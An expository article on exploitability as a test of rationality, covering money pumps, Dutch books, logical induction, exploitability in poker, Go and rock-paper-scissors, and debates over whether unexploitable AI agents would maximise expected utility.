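# Exploitability by adversaries as a test of rationality in AI agents

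## What it means for an agent to be exploitable

An agent is exploitable if some adversary can make it lose, by its own standard of value, something it could have kept. The agent can be anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Philosophers and economists have long treated exploitability as a sign of irrationality. In an essay published in 1931, the philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked that if a person's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, a clever bettor could profit from that person whatever happened. Computer scientists later used the same idea to grade programs that play poker and Go, and some now apply it to language models. These groups use the same term and the same basic structure, but they disagree about who the adversary is and what counts as a loss.

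### Preferences, beliefs and utilities

An agent prefers A to B if it would choose A over B. Normally it would also give up something, perhaps very little, to have A instead of B. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study, opens with a dean in 1955 who has three contracts ready for a job candidate. The candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, because it has more prestige for only slightly less money, and prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the same reason. Yet the candidate also prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because it pays a lot more. Starting with the full professorship, the candidate pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to get the full professorship back. A money pump is a series of trades like this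 one, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it paying for something it could have kept for free.

An agent's beliefs can also make it exploitable. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, which decision theorists tie to a price. Someone with credence 0.3 in rain tomorrow should regard 30 cents as a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. An adversary can sell the forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one pays out, so the forecaster loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. A Dutch book is a set of bets like these, each fair by the agent's own credences, that together guarantee it a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the theorem that such a set exists whenever an agent's betting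 prices break the axioms of probability. Credences that fit a single probability distribution are called coherent, and no Dutch book can be made against them, given suitable limits on the bets.

Utility is a number representing how much an agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A gamble with a 0.3 chance of an outcome worth 10 and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of 3, so an agent that maximizes expected utility would choose a sure outcome worth 4 over the gamble. The utilities reflect the agent's own values, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* stresses, and the rule doesn't specify what anyone ought to want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory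 of instrumental rationality, meaning rationality in the pursuit of ends one already has. Its defenders derive it from a few axioms about preferences, and money-pump arguments are one way to defend those axioms.

In game theory, a strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action for everything the player might have observed. A game is zero-sum if whatever one player wins, the other loses. Go is zero-sum, and so is two-player poker if the house takes no fee.

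### The general template

Most versions of the test fit one formula. For an agent π and a class 𝒜 of permitted adversaries,

exploitability(π) = the maximum, over all adversaries a in 𝒜, of [baseline − V(π, a)]

where V(π, a) is what the agent ends up with, on the chosen standard of value, when it faces adversary a. The baseline is what the agent could have had. For a money pump it is whatever the agent held before the first trade, and for a Dutch book it is the zero profit of not betting.

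*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines a strategy's exploitability in a zero-sum game as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. The value of the game is the average payoff a player can secure by playing as well as possible against an opponent who does the same. This baseline matters in any game whose rules favour one seat, because a perfect player in the worse seat loses on average, and without the baseline the measure would count those losses as exploitation.

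Rock-paper-scissors illustrates how exploitability is calculated. Score 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0. An agent that always plays rock loses 1 point every round to its worst adversary, which always plays paper. An agent that picks each throw with probability one third wins, loses and ties equally often against any opponent, even one that knows its strategy, so its exploitability is 0. An agent that throws 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors falls in between. Its worst adversary always throws rock, which wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%, for a gain of 0.4 points per round.

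Memory alone does not protect an agent from exploitation. A rock-paper-scissors program might always play the throw that would have beaten its opponent's last one. An opponent who has just played rock knows that the program will play paper next, and answers with scissors. The program will then play rock, which the opponent beats with paper, and the opponent can keep winning this way every round. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* that every deterministic strategy in this game is fully exploitable.

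They also measured exploitability in practice, using 43 programs from two tournaments of the early 2000s with matches of 1,000 rounds. Always-rock lost all 1,000 rounds to its toughest opponent. With only the 43 programs as adversaries, the average program lost 316.1 points per match to its toughest opponent. The researchers then trained eight learning algorithms against each program separately and took the best result, and the average loss for the same programs rose to 420.3. A figure obtained from a limited class of adversaries is therefore a lower bound on exploitability, provided that noise doesn't inflate it. Uniform random play measured 9.31 instead of 0, which the researchers attributed partly to taking a maximum over noisy estimates, since this can select an opponent that was lucky rather than skilled.

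Zero exploitability is also a modest achievement. Random play averaged 0 points against the tournament programs, many of which are easy to beat. It is one player's part of a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone). Because it ignores the opponent, it can't be exploited, but it also wins nothing on average. The program Greenberg, which won the second tournament, averaged 288 points per match and lost fewer than 4 to the opponent that did best against it. Language models have done worse on both measures. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that used a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to predict the opponent's next throw and then played the throw that beats it. The agent averaged 193.2 points against the same programs but lost 67.2 to the one that did best against it. Lanctot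 and colleagues argue that a good agent needs both high returns and robustness, and these results support them.

At the other end of the scale, exploitability can fail to distinguish strong agents from weak ones. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) compare a strong chess program that one line of play can beat with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, even though the first is a much better player. They propose also measuring how much training an adversary needs to find the winning line.

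### Four choices

Versions of the test differ in what the adversary may offer or do, what it knows and can compute, whether the loss is guaranteed or only expected on average, and whose values are used to measure the loss.

The exploiter's permitted moves matter because an exploiter with a wide enough range of moves could defeat any agent. In a money pump, the exploiter may only propose trades, which the agent is free to refuse. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) limited their adversaries to the ordinary moves of placing a stone or passing. They contrast this with other researchers' attack, which adds moves to the board that the victim would never have chosen. They note that an attacker who controlled the victim's moves could make it resign. Every player would fail that test, so we would learn nothing about a particular player from its failure.

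It is harder to settle how much the exploiter may know. *Money-Pump Arguments* requires that the exploiter know nothing about what will happen that the agent does not, since losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. The classical Dutch book sets no such limit on knowledge of logic and mathematics, so a bookie who has worked out the 87,653rd digit of π can take a sure profit from anyone who is still unsure of it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) observe in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that only an agent that knows every logical truth could avoid such losses. They therefore limit the adversary's computing power. Logical induction, their theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, admits only trading strategies that run in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than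 some fixed power of the size of the problem.

A similar limit applies in games, even though the adversary may know the agent's entire strategy. When Timbers and colleagues search for the best reply to a poker program, the search can use the program's strategy but not its hidden cards. I would not call a poker player irrational for losing to a cheat who has seen the cards. In both settings, the exploiter may know the agent thoroughly but has no private access to the facts the agent is uncertain about.

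A sure loss occurs however the world turns out, while an expected loss is only an average. Money pumps and Dutch books produce sure losses. A poker player with a bad strategy faces an expected loss and may still win tonight, as may the 60%-scissors player in any single round. Even the sure loss from a Dutch book follows only if the bets are placed and settled, as the *Dutch Book Arguments* entry points out. An agent with incoherent credences may never meet a bookie, or may decline to bet. The Dutch book theorem therefore establishes that the agent is vulnerable, and how much this matters depends on who is around to exploit it.

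Calling an agent exploitable also requires a standard of value for judging its losses. The money pump argument is forceful because it uses the agent's own preferences, so the agent cannot reply that it never cared about what it lost. In poker and Go, the rules set the standard, chips or wins, and researchers assume that the program is built to pursue it. When an AI agent buys or negotiates for a person or organisation (its principal), the obvious standard is the principal's.

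| Version | What the adversary may do | What it knows and can compute | Kind of loss | Whose values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money pumps | Offer a series of trades | The agent's preferences, but nothing about the future that the agent lacks | Sure | The agent's own preferences |
| Dutch books | Bet for or against events at the agent's own prices | The agent's credences and the logical relations between events; no limit on computing | Sure | Money, in bets that are fair by the agent's own credences |
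| Logical induction | Buy and sell shares in mathematical statements, day after day | All prices so far; polynomial-time strategies only | Unlimited over time, while the adversary's own risk stays limited | Money, at the agent's own prices |
| Poker | Play legally | The agent's whole strategy, but not its hidden cards | Expected | Chips |
| Go | Play legally | Can run the agent's neural network on any position, but cannot read its internal weights | Expected, as a win rate | Winning under the rules |

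Logical induction fits the template least well. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines an agent as exploitable if a trader's winnings can grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. An agent can therefore lose a great deal of money and still pass the test.

### Why AI researchers want a behavioural test

AI researchers have no agreed definition of a rational agent. *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), describes several. "Perfect rationality" means maximising expected utility with every action, which is infeasible in most environments. "Bounded rationality" means settling for the first option that is good enough. "Bounded optimality" means doing as well as any agent could with the same computing resources. A program might be rational by one definition and irrational by another.

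The survey also notes that behaviour is easier to observe and assess than reasoning. Economists reached the same point long ago. Using Paul Samuelson's 1938 theory of revealed preference, they infer what people want from what they buy. Exploitability goes one step further. A tester who has watched an agent hand over $60 and end up where it began does not need to know how the agent reasoned, or whether it reasoned at all.

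Dutch books are particularly useful for testing language models because it is unclear which goal to judge a model by. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe a mismatch in which developers train the models to predict the next piece of text, but users assess the output as they would human speech. A Dutch book avoids part of this difficulty because it checks the model's stated probabilities against one another, not against an outside goal. It also doesn't depend on knowing the outcome, so *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses it to score forecasts of events that have not yet resolved, which no test of accuracy can do.

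A coherence score can be read as describing a model's responses, which may or may not reflect anything that should be called belief. It does not measure accuracy. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent, and no bookie can build a Dutch book against that forecast. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for bets spread over time: a sure loss shows that a procedure's valuations conflict with one another, but not that any of its predictions is wrong.

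## Money pumps: losing through a series of trades

The job candidate who paid the dean $60 had circular preferences. Philosophers have designed similar money pumps for agents that depart from expected utility theory in other ways, hoping to show that only an agent that maximises expected utility is safe from all of them. The most complete attempt is *Money-Pump Arguments*, by Johan Gustafsson. Money pumps work better against some kinds of preference than others, and the inventor of one of the best doubts that being exploited by it proves an agent irrational.

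### The four axioms

Expected utility theory follows from four axioms about preferences between prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, like a lottery ticket. An outcome that is certain to happen is also a prospect. In the usual notation, X ≻ Y means the agent prefers X to Y, X ∼ Y means it is indifferent between them, and X ≿ Y means it likes X at least as much as Y.

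- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then the agent prefers a lottery that gives X with probability p and otherwise Z to a lottery that gives Y with probability p and otherwise Z. This holds for every Z and for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then the agent prefers some lottery between X and Z to having Y for certain, and prefers Y for certain to some other lottery between X and Z.

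A theorem that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work of 1944 shows that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility if and only if it satisfies all four axioms. The theorem does not address exploitation, so money-pump arguments have to show, for each axiom, that an agent that violates it can be exploited. They need further assumptions to do this.

### The standard pump, and how foresight stops it

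Cyclic preferences can arise from ordinary tastes. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and prefers less sugar when two cups taste the same. But the drinker can tell one lump from three, and likes three better. If A, B and C are the cups with one, two and three lumps, the drinker's preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

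Suppose the drinker has cup A and would pay 10 cents each time to swap their cup for one they prefer, no matter how many times they had already paid. An exploiter makes three offers.

1. Swap A for C, for 10 cents. The drinker prefers C and accepts.
2. Swap C for B, for another 10 cents. The drinker prefers B and accepts, and is now 20 cents down.
3. Swap B for A, for another 10 cents. The drinker prefers A and accepts.

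The drinker has the original cup back and is 30 cents poorer. If we grant Gustafsson's assumption that a real preference is always worth some tiny payment, the drinker can't avoid this loss by refusing ever to pay.

The pump works only on an agent that treats each offer as the last. A fair test must tell the agent the whole schedule in advance. The drinker can then use backward induction, working out the last choice first and reasoning back to the present. At the third offer, the drinker would pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to cup A with 30 cents gone, while refusing it leaves cup C with 10 cents gone. The drinker prefers C to A, so refuses. The first offer is then a choice between keeping A and getting C for 10 cents. The drinker accepts and makes only that one trade, paying a fair price for a better cup.

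The prices don't matter much here. Rabinowicz points out in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that an agent that correctly foresees where the first trade will lead makes that trade only if it prefers the final outcome to what it already has. By then, many philosophers had concluded that foresight protected agents with cyclic preferences from money pumps.

### Pumps that work despite foresight

Rabinowicz had reached the same conclusion before finding a counterexample in the autumn of 1997. In the counterexample, the exploiter is persistent and repeats a refused offer at the next stage, with three stages in all. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a simpler version in which the agent pays only for the final swap, from B back to A. A− is A minus that payment. The agent prefers A to A−, A− to B, B to C, and C to both A and A−.

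At the last stage, the agent accepts the offer because it prefers the new item and no more offers will follow. At the middle stage, an agent that accepted the first offer has C. If it accepts again, it will get B and then A−. If it refuses, it will keep C and then swap it for B. It prefers A− to B, so it accepts. An agent that refused the first offer still has A. If it accepts now, it will get C and then B. If it refuses, it will end up with C. It prefers B to C, so it also accepts. At the first stage, therefore, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B. The agent prefers A−, so it accepts, makes all three trades and pays to get back what it started with.

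Dougherty (2014) retells this in *A Deluxe Money Pump* with an ice-cream seller, Mr Whippee, and a customer who starts with vanilla. Refusing the first deal doesn't guarantee that she ends up with the vanilla, because she may accept the same deal later.

The reasoning has a gap because it relies on predictions about what the agent would do after moves that are irrational by that same reasoning. If accepting the first offer is rational, then an agent that refused it has made a mistake, and might expect to make more. It is just as consistent for the agent to think that accepting would be the mistake, and that after accepting it might blunder again and finish with C. If it expects to finish with B by refusing, it refuses, since it prefers B to C, and the pump fails.

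Gustafsson and Rabinowicz closed the gap by reversing the order of offers. In their Upfront Money Pump, the agent starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the trading. The exploiter first offers to leave in exchange for a small payment. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers B in exchange for A. If the agent refuses again, the exploiter offers C in exchange for A. The table shows the reasoning backward from the last offer.

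| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: swap A for C | C | A | Accept, because C ≻ A |
| Second: swap A for B | B | C, through the third offer | Accept, because B ≻ C |
| First: pay to keep A | A− | B, through the second offer | Accept, because A− ≻ B |

The coffee drinker would hand over 10 cents at once for the cup already on the table.

Every recommended move here ends the game, so we can show that refusing the first offer is irrational without assuming anything about how the agent would behave after a mistake. Suppose refusing the first offer were rational. The agent would then reach the second offer still rational and still trusting its own rationality. If refusing the second offer were also rational, the agent would rationally take C at the third. But it could foresee this at the second offer, where it could have B, which it prefers to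 C. Refusing the second offer is therefore irrational, and the agent would take B. It could foresee that at the first offer, where it could have A−, which it prefers to B. So refusing the first offer is irrational. The argument assumes only that an agent that has made no mistakes stays rational, and expects to stay rational, as long as it makes none.

The exploiter can make the loss as large as it likes, provided that the agent's preferences hold despite a one-cent difference in price, however much the agent is already paying. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a longer version in which the agent pays $1,000,000.02 at the first offer. With steps of one cent, the agent pays this to avoid about 100 million further offers. No exploiter could make that many offers, so the example shows only what the preferences imply. A loss of one cent is enough for the philosophical argument.

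Dougherty's pump doesn't rely on backward induction. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. It is offered a unit of A in exchange for a unit of C, a unit of C in exchange for a unit of B, and a unit of B in exchange for a unit of A plus a payment. It prefers to accept each offer regardless of what it does about the others, and accepting all three leaves it with the same goods and less money. This pump applies to fewer cases, because the goods must come in units and the agent's desire for another unit mustn't depend on how many it has.

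### Ties and gambles

Transitivity applies to indifference as well as strict preference. An agent violates it if it prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between C and A. *Money-Pump Arguments* turns this into a cycle by replacing A with A−, which is A minus a small amount of money. The agent should prefer C to A−, and if the reduction is small enough, it still prefers A− to B. This gives the cycle B ≻ C ≻ A− ≻ B, which the Upfront Money Pump can exploit.

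A money pump against someone who violates independence must involve chance. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a one-in-two chance of $3 million, since the gamble could leave them with nothing. Many of them also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now either choice could leave them with nothing. Both preferences seem sensible, but together they violate independence. The second pair has the same options as the first, except that each now carries a one-in-three chance of getting nothing instead.

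Suppose such a person has a ticket that has a 2/3 chance of turning into a coin flip for $3 million and is otherwise worthless, so it gives them a one-in-three chance of $3 million overall. An exploiter asks for $100 to go away. If the person refuses and the ticket turns into a coin flip, the exploiter will offer $1 million for it, and the person knows they would accept. Refusing to pay now therefore amounts to taking a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and the person prefers the original ticket, even after losing $100. So they pay, and whatever the outcome, they end up $100 worse off than if they had refused both offers.

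### Options the agent can't compare

Completeness is harder to defend. A traveller who has won a trip to Boston, and could have a trip to Austin instead, might neither prefer one trip to the other nor be indifferent between them. If the traveller were indifferent, taking a dollar off the value of the Boston trip would make Austin preferable. Instead, the traveller prefers Boston to Boston minus a dollar but can't rank Austin against either. Only this insensitivity to small changes gives the distinction between indifference and a gap in preferences any practical content. Gustafsson notes that merely relabelling an expected-utility maximiser's ties as gaps would make it no more exploitable.

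The simplest pump for such preferences has two steps. An exploiter offers the traveller, who holds a trip to Boston, a trip to Austin in exchange, and then offers to swap back for a dollar. The traveller's preferences permit both swaps, and making both leaves the traveller with the original trip and a dollar less. But the traveller doesn't have to make both. A traveller who stops at Austin has lost nothing, and the exploiter has only exchanged one trip for another.

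To get a money pump that compels the agent, Gustafsson adds a principle of precaution. Moving to Austin opens up an outcome worse than Boston and none that the traveller prefers to Boston, so the principle requires staying in Boston. Gustafsson defends the principle by considering a traveller who has made both swaps, one of which must have been an error. It can't have been the second, because Boston was no longer available and the traveller considered Boston minus a dollar no worse than Austin, so it must have been the first. Whether the first swap was rational can't depend on what the traveller did afterwards, so it was an error even for a traveller who then stopped at Austin.

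A cautious traveller is safe from the two-step pump but loses to a longer one. The traveller has the Boston trip, and trading ends if they accept any of four offers.

1. Pay $1 and keep Boston.
2. Pay $2 and keep Boston.
3. Swap Boston for Austin.
4. Swap Boston for Austin minus $1.

At the fourth offer, the traveller might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer might therefore end in Austin minus $1 and can't end in anything the traveller prefers to Austin, so precaution requires taking Austin. At the second offer, the traveller is in effect choosing between Boston minus $2 and Austin, which they can't rank, so either might happen. Refusing the first offer might therefore end in Boston minus $2 and can't lead to anything the traveller prefers to Boston minus $1, so precaution requires paying the dollar.

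The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. In the two-step pump, a traveller who gave up Boston for Austin will then refuse Boston minus $1. In the four-step pump, a traveller who has turned down Austin won't accept Austin minus $1, and one who has refused to pay $1 won't pay $2. The policy rules out both of the bad outcomes that the traveller would have paid to guard against, so the traveller no longer has a reason to pay.

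The policy also never makes such an agent act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the whole schedule. Suppose the agent had turned down X and the policy then made it choose Z over a better option Y because Y is worse than X. Since Z is worse than Y, Z is also worse than X. Every available option is then worse than X, and an agent with foresight would not have turned down X to reach this point.

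Gustafsson considers a closely related policy, which is to stick to one's plan unless one prefers to depart from it. He accepts that the argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this policy, but denies that it does. He relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. On this view, the traveller had a good reason to avoid Austin minus $1 while Austin without the $1 loss was available. By the fourth offer it is no longer available, so the reason no longer applies, and continuing to act on it would mean caring about a sunk cost.

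Gustafsson and Thornley disagree partly because Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires and Thornley is asking what an advanced AI would do. If exploitability is the test, Thornley has the stronger position, since an agent that follows the policy doesn't lose the dollar, whether or not rationality requires it to follow the policy. But the policy makes the agent harder to study from outside. After the agent gives up Boston for Austin, it will treat Austin as better than Boston minus a dollar. Its choices therefore begin to look like those of an agent with complete preferences, and they depend on a history that the observer may not have seen.

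Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, the full independence axiom and continuity all assume completeness. The pumps against cyclic preferences and the $3 million gambler don't, so they still work if completeness fails, but the argument for expected utility theory no longer goes through.

### Continuity

Gustafsson concedes that violating continuity exposes an agent only to something close to a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for a second bar. This violates continuity. The agent would pay the same fixed price to remove a risk of death whether it was one in a million or one in a trillion. An exploiter can therefore collect a fixed sum for something that almost certainly makes no difference. But the exploiter has to remove a small risk in return, so the agent's loss isn't a sure one.

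An agent can fail to maximise expected utility even if no money pump can force a sure loss on it. One example is an agent that always picks the prospect with the smallest chance of the worst outcome and looks at the next-worst outcome only to break ties. Such an agent can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, and Gustafsson acknowledges that no pump can force a sure loss on it. He still considers it irrational to pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small change in the odds, but grants that this is perhaps less obvious than the irrationality of paying for what one could keep for free. The argument is also much weaker if some outcomes can rationally be infinitely worse than others, as many people might say of death.

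### Plans, memory and endless offers

Edward McClennen argued that a resolute agent, one that adopts a plan and then carries it out, is not vulnerable to money pumps. In the Upfront Money Pump, the coffee drinker could resolve to refuse all three offers, and would then keep cup A and all of their money.

Much depends on why the drinker refuses the last offer, which is to swap A for C. If the drinker still prefers C, Gustafsson regards refusing as irrational in itself, because the plan no longer serves anything the drinker wants. If adopting the plan has changed the drinker's preferences, so that C no longer appeals, then the drinker has escaped by giving up the cycle, as the money-pump argument recommended. And if the plan makes it impossible to accept C, the drinker is like Odysseus tied to the mast, and has used an option that wasn't in the original problem and that an exploiter could charge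 for. Rabinowicz rejects this last reply, because a resolute agent still decides at every step whether to carry on, but regards resoluteness as a useful kind of self-control that people have in varying degrees, not as a requirement of rationality.

Arif Ahmed proposed a related defence, in which the agent avoids any move that might lead to an outcome it wouldn't have picked from the full menu at the start. Gustafsson replied that refusing the first offer is still irrational given the agent's cyclic preferences. When Ahmed pointed out that such an agent keeps its money, Gustafsson answered that this was beside the point, since the question was whether the preferences are rational. Gustafsson also built a more elaborate pump, with chance events, that catches Ahmed's agent as well. People generally don't let anyone pump them repeatedly, but Gustafsson doesn't see this as a problem, because a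 person who changes their mind after the first loss has learned the lesson. Losses do matter for measuring exploitability, though. An agent with cyclic pairwise preferences can avoid losing anything if it plans well, and a test that counts losses won't detect the cycle.

A simpler objection is that an agent that remembers starting with A would notice that it was about to pay to get A back. But under decision-tree separability, lost opportunities shouldn't affect the choice between the options that remain, so a drinker in the standard pump who remembers having had A for free still prefers A− to B. The drinker might answer that the real option is "A− when I could have had A", and that this is worse than B. But if any difference in history can make two outcomes count as different, then no series of choices is inconsistent. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational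 to care about the difference, and denies that it is rational to care, for its own sake, about having been pumped. That denial is a substantive claim about what agents may value, and an opponent who thinks that people may reasonably resent being cheated need not accept it.

Others object that money pumps would make even ordinary preferences count as irrational. Suppose an exploiter offers an endless series of trades, each of which gives the agent a little more money, but an agent that accepts every one must return everything and pay a penalty. Accepting seems right at each step, so an agent with ordinary preferences ends up losing. Gustafsson replies that foresight prevents this. If rationality required accepting every offer, the agent could see at the start that accepting the first would lead to the penalty, and would refuse it. So rationality can't require accepting them all. It is less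 clear what the agent should do instead, because one more trade would always have been better, which makes any stopping point arbitrary. Gustafsson offers only a sketch of an answer, in which the agent keeps what it had. The agent then forgoes a sure gain, so the defence works only if passing up free money is less of a fault than handing money over. The problem doesn't arise in tests with a finite number of offers.

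### Does exploitation prove irrationality?

Rabinowicz's pump works only if the exploiter comes back after every refusal and the agent expects this. In the Upfront Money Pump, the exploiter must also follow up each refusal, but with a different offer. If the exploiter made one offer and left, the coffee drinker could say no. Rabinowicz noticed that another well-known trap also depends on the exploiter persisting after a refusal, and that its victim may be entirely reasonable.

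The victim has good grounds to expect that a future brainwashing will make them too sceptical about some claim H. E is the event that their probability for H tomorrow is 1/2. The victim gives E a probability of 1/5, and thinks that if E happens, the right probability for H will be 3/4. A bookmaker sells them two bets that are fair by their present probabilities. The first costs $1 and pays $5 if E happens. The second costs $15 and pays $20 if H is true, with a refund if E doesn't happen. If E happens, the bookmaker buys back the second bet for $10, which is fair by the victim's new probability. The victim has then gained $4 on the first bet and lost $5 on the second. If E doesn't happen, they lose $1 on the first bet and get the refund on the second, so they lose $1 in either case.

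A victim with foresight might refuse the early bets. But suppose the bookmaker will make tomorrow's offer regardless, and adds a small reward for every bet accepted. The victim knows that tomorrow's self will take the offer, so accepting the early bets at today's fair prices plus a reward can only help. The victim therefore takes them all and loses. Yet it would be odd to call someone irrational for distrusting a brainwashed future self. Rabinowicz concludes that exploitability by itself doesn't prove irrationality, and that cyclic preferences may not prove it either. Such preferences can have good grounds. For example, a person may reasonably think that each extra walk across a lawn saves time and does no visible harm, and also that a thousand walks would ruin the lawn and aren't worth the time saved.

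Rabinowicz admits that the cases differ in an important way. The person awaiting brainwashing disagrees with their future self, while an agent with stable cyclic preferences expects its preferences to stay the same. Gustafsson argues that this difference matters. An exploiter can easily pump a married couple with a joint account if one spouse prefers C to A and A to B while the other prefers B to C, even though neither spouse is irrational. But if all the successive selves of one agent want the same things and know what the earlier ones did, it is hard to see why they would fail to coordinate unless their preferences are at fault.

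Gustafsson's argument also needs a principle connecting possible losses to actual irrationality. The principle is that if preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in at least one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because being rational shouldn't be a matter of luck. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a money pump is likely to occur. In their joint paper, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz left open whether exploitability establishes irrationality, and said the question would need a paper of its own.

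### Would an unexploitable AI maximise expected utility?

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would come to maximise expected utility, since anything else would leave them open to guaranteed losses. Writers on AI safety often supported this claim by citing "coherence theorems". Thornley objects that no theorem establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book theorems are, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that if no other policy dominates an agent's policy, the agent must be maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. A defender can combine the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with Gustafsson's money pumps, which appeared years after most of these claims, but the result is an argument with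 disputable premises, including decision-tree separability, rather than a theorem.

The philosopher Adam Bales goes further in his paper *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* According to Harris's account of the paper, *Summary*, predicting an AI's behaviour in this way requires three claims: that the AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what an expected-utility maximiser will do. Bales argues that all three are false.

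Bales argues against the claim that AI will avoid exploitation by pointing to companies. Their boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when no member has them, yet companies survive in competitive markets. Guarding against every possible pump is computationally intractable, and there is no benefit in guarding against pumps that nobody will ever set up. An agent with flawless preferences can still lose heavily to someone who knows more about the stock market. A merely possible pump may be enough for Gustafsson's argument that a set of preferences is irrational, but the argument about AI relies on competition and training, which can be expected to remove only weaknesses that cause losses in practice.

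The argument that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation fails at the continuity axiom. As Gustafsson conceded, an agent can violate continuity without ever suffering a guaranteed loss. Bales calls such an agent's willingness to pay for a vanishingly small chance of something better "quasi-exploitability", and sees no strong reason to expect AI systems to avoid it. It may even be appropriate when the stakes are very high.

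We cannot predict what an AI will do just from knowing that it maximises expected utility, because the theory places so few limits on what an agent may want. Whatever an AI does, we can describe it as maximising a utility function that gives a high value to the outcome it brings about and zero to everything else. We would also need to know which utility function the AI has, perhaps from how its developers trained it, and our predictions would then depend mostly on our assumptions about the training. Bales allows that AI systems may approximately avoid exploitation in particular settings, such as dealings with people or other agents who are likely to try to exploit them.

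## Measuring a guaranteed loss from probabilities and purchases

If AI systems avoid exploitation only approximately, as Bales allows, we need to measure how exploitable they are. Checking whether a Dutch book or a money pump exists gives only a yes-or-no answer. Statisticians and economists get a number by limiting how much the adversary may bet or trade, then calculating the most it can be sure of winning.

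### The largest sure profit

In 1937 the statistician Bruno de Finetti published the theorem behind the Dutch book test. Under this theorem, a finite list of stated probabilities is safe from Dutch books if and only if a single probability distribution matches every number on the list. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes grading AI systems with theorems of this form. If no bettor can guarantee a profit against a system's answers, those answers violate none of the laws of probability.

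The size of a Dutch book means little by itself, because a bettor who is sure of winning a cent can multiply every bet by a million. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore treats Dutch books as a yes-or-no diagnostic. To get a meaningful number, we have to cap the size of the bets.

Suppose a forecaster states a probability pᵢ for each event i. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ, which is the amount that a ticket on event i pays if the event happens. The ticket costs bᵢ × pᵢ, and a negative stake means that the bettor sells the ticket instead of buying it. List the possible outcomes in just enough detail to settle every event, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. If the stakes may add up to at most 1, ignoring their signs, the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee is

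L(p) = max over stakes b, of the min over outcomes j, of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

The arbitrage profit is the largest profit, L, that can be guaranteed in every outcome. A computer can find it by linear programming, a fast method for maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums.

Small cases can be worked by hand. Suppose a forecaster gives probability 0.30 to rain on Saturday, 0.35 to rain on Sunday and 0.80 to rain on at least one of the two days. The last number is too high because it can't exceed the sum of the other two, 0.65. A bettor buys a $1 ticket on rain for each day and sells a $1 ticket on rain on at least one of them.

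| Weather | Saturday ticket, bought for $0.30 | Sunday ticket, bought for $0.35 | Weekend ticket, sold for $0.80 | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry both days | −0.30 | −0.35 | +0.80 | $0.15 |
| Rain on Saturday only | +0.70 | −0.35 | −0.20 | $0.15 |
| Rain on Sunday only | −0.30 | +0.65 | −0.20 | $0.15 |
| Rain on both days | +0.70 | +0.65 | −0.20 | $1.15 |

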